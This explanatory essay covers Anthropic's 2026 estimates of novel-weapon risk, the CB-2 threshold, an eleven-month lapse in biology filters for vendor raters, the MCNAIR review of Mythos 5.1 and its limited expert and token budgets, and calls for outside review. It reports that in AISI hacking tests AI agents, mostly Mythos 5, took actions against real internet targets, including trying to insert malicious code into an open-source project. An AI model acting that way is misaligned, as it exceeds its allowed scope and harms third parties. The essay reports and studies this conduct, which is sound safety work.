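In August, Anthropic roughly estimated the danger from novel weapons. As Mowshowitz reports the estimates, each potential attacker has a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, and each attempt has a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. Once such a weapon exists, the chance that somebody uses or accidentally releases it is 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500, for each attacker, that such a weapon is produced and then used or released within a decade.

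Anthropic's overall estimates run from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz asked how many attackers Anthropic had in mind. The number seems to be about ten, because both ends of the overall range are ten times the corresponding figures for a single attacker.

He thought several numbers were too low, particularly the chance of an accidental release, given the history of laboratory accidents. He also objected to treating the top of the range as a cautious estimate when the whole model is so uncertain. He pointed out that even a 2% chance per decade of such a catastrophe is a very serious risk.

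Publishing the numbers was still useful, because people can now argue about each one, but it does little to settle whether a model has crossed CB-2. That determination depends on how much the model changes the chance that an attempt succeeds. A model that raised this chance from 1% to 10% would make the danger ten times as great, and the result would still fall within Anthropic's range.

### Safeguards and incidents in the same report

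For known weapons, Anthropic now acts as though its models have crossed the threshold, so its argument depends on safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a lapse in those safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people hired by outside vendors to rate Claude's answers used it without the filters that block dangerous biology, in roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught.

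For eleven months, Anthropic did not notice that one of its ASL-3 protections was missing for a large group of users. The gap began in the same month that Anthropic introduced those protections. Anthropic searched the conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse, but it retroactively raised its February rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", mainly because of hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, AI agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including the most serious, an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic thought its existing arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the more cautious rating. Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium".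 He also found it odd that Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, since OpenAI and Google both have one.

### The MCNAIR review of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic judged that the next model, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It held this view "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version. A group called MCNAIR then assessed the public evidence and agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2, but thought this level of testing would be too shallow for more powerful models.

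MCNAIR's main concern was how few people were involved. The most important evidence was experts' opinions of the model's judgement and ideas, and MCNAIR estimated that fewer than ten experts may have provided it. Only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

Nine experts would probably notice a problem that three could easily miss. Suppose that a third of all qualified experts would give a model the top rating, the share that Anthropic had treated as a warning sign in April. If Anthropic picked nine experts at random, the chance that none of them would give that rating is (2/3)^9, or about 3%. With three experts, it is about 30%. Experts chosen by a company are not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger.

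MCNAIR also pointed out that such evaluations are slow. If models improve faster or a company starts using them internally before release, there may be no time to gather experts and grade their reports. It wanted new automated tests for CB-2 and complained that Anthropic had introduced none since at least May 28, when it published the system card for Opus 4.8. The complaint is stronger than MCNAIR realised, because the RNA test it dated to that card was already in the April card for Mythos Preview, with the same limits on time and tokens.

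### Fifty dollars of tokens

In the RNA test, the model is given measurements of how well some sequences work, and has to predict how well others will work and design better ones. The human specialists were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model got a graphics processor, one million tokens and up to two hours for running its tools.

MCNAIR suspected that this budget was too small to show what Mythos 5.1 could do. It priced a million tokens at $50 and a research scientist's time in this field at $150 to $250 an hour. A specialist's time therefore costs between $300 (two hours at $150) and $750 (three hours at $250), or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. Renting a processor for two hours usually costs only a few dollars, so including it hardly changes the result. MCNAIR wrote that the humans had 2 to 10 times the resources, which is lower than its own figures imply,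 and did not explain the difference.

Equal spending isn't really the right standard, because CB-2 is about a team with millions of dollars, which would not stop at $50 or $750 if a larger budget got better sequences. How much the score improves with more tokens is more important. MCNAIR asked Anthropic to raise the budget, publish scores at several budgets or justify the current one. McFadyen and colleagues had shown that larger budgets raise scores a lot on some tasks and barely at all on others, so nobody can know the effect on this test without running it.

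The missing tokens might not matter much. The two-hour limit on tools may stop the model before it runs out of tokens, and Anthropic regards success on this test as necessary for designing novel biological sequences but far from sufficient for making a weapon. But with this budget, Mythos Preview had already outscored more than 90% of the human specialists at prediction. The remaining mark was the best human score, and a modest improvement from a bigger budget could be enough to pass it. This doubt would also be one of the easiest in the dispute to resolve.

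### Who checked the evidence

MCNAIR was most critical of the lack of outside checking. For other risks, including those from autonomous AI, Anthropic had given third parties a nearly final version of Mythos 5.1. It disclosed no such arrangement for biology and chemistry, where its conclusion depended most on opinion and it was least confident. Similarly, in its summary of the Mythos 5 findings, Anthropic cited METR's external testing to support its conclusion about AI research but cited no comparable check on CB-2.

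MCNAIR proposed a modest remedy, in which an independent organisation would see all the non-public data behind the determination, ask follow-up questions and publish its conclusions. Its model was a report that SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, had written on a recent Anthropic risk report. That example makes it difficult to argue that biology is too sensitive for outside review. Because Anthropic may release several models between risk reports, MCNAIR called for a similar review of every major release.

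SecureBio has also helped build some of Anthropic's biology tests. That gives it the expertise to assess the evidence, but a reviewer that had not helped build them could better judge whether they were the right tests.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because they depended on Anthropic's internal software, private methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. Simula compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google, and found the same problem throughout the industry. It thought Anthropic was more open than its competitors about how its models compare with others and about test answers leaking into training data. But it reported that Anthropic had added a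 background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. Outsiders who test the public model may therefore underestimate what Anthropic's staff can get from it.

The finding concerns headline results, most of which advertise what a model can do. Simula did not test the models itself. Security is a reason to keep the questions in tests of dangerous capabilities private, but not the software, budgets or settings. If nobody can repeat a test, it becomes more important for someone who has seen the underlying results to review it.

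Anthropic has changed some of its rules in response to the difficulty of outside review. Since July, several reviewers can each take a different part of an unredacted risk report, so a biosecurity organisation could check the biology without judging the rest. Anthropic must also tell the public when it has removed material from a report. However, the same update reduced employees' access to the complete version. All staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to see it, and now at least 200 employees are. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely. None of these changes requires an outside review of the CB-2 determination when a new model comes out.

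### Mythos 5.2

In November, Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but he doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden leap in ability before it happened.

His doubt applies to CB-2 more than to most thresholds, because Anthropic defined it as a step change in what attackers can do, while Anthropic's methods are better suited to gradual improvement. Experts compare a new model with the previous one, and a trial with a dozen people can show that participants now make four critical errors, down from six or seven. If the remaining errors all come from the same weakness, such as a failure to question bad assumptions, the next model could fix most of them at once. Anthropic would find out only by testing that model with enough experts and a large enough budget to see the difference.
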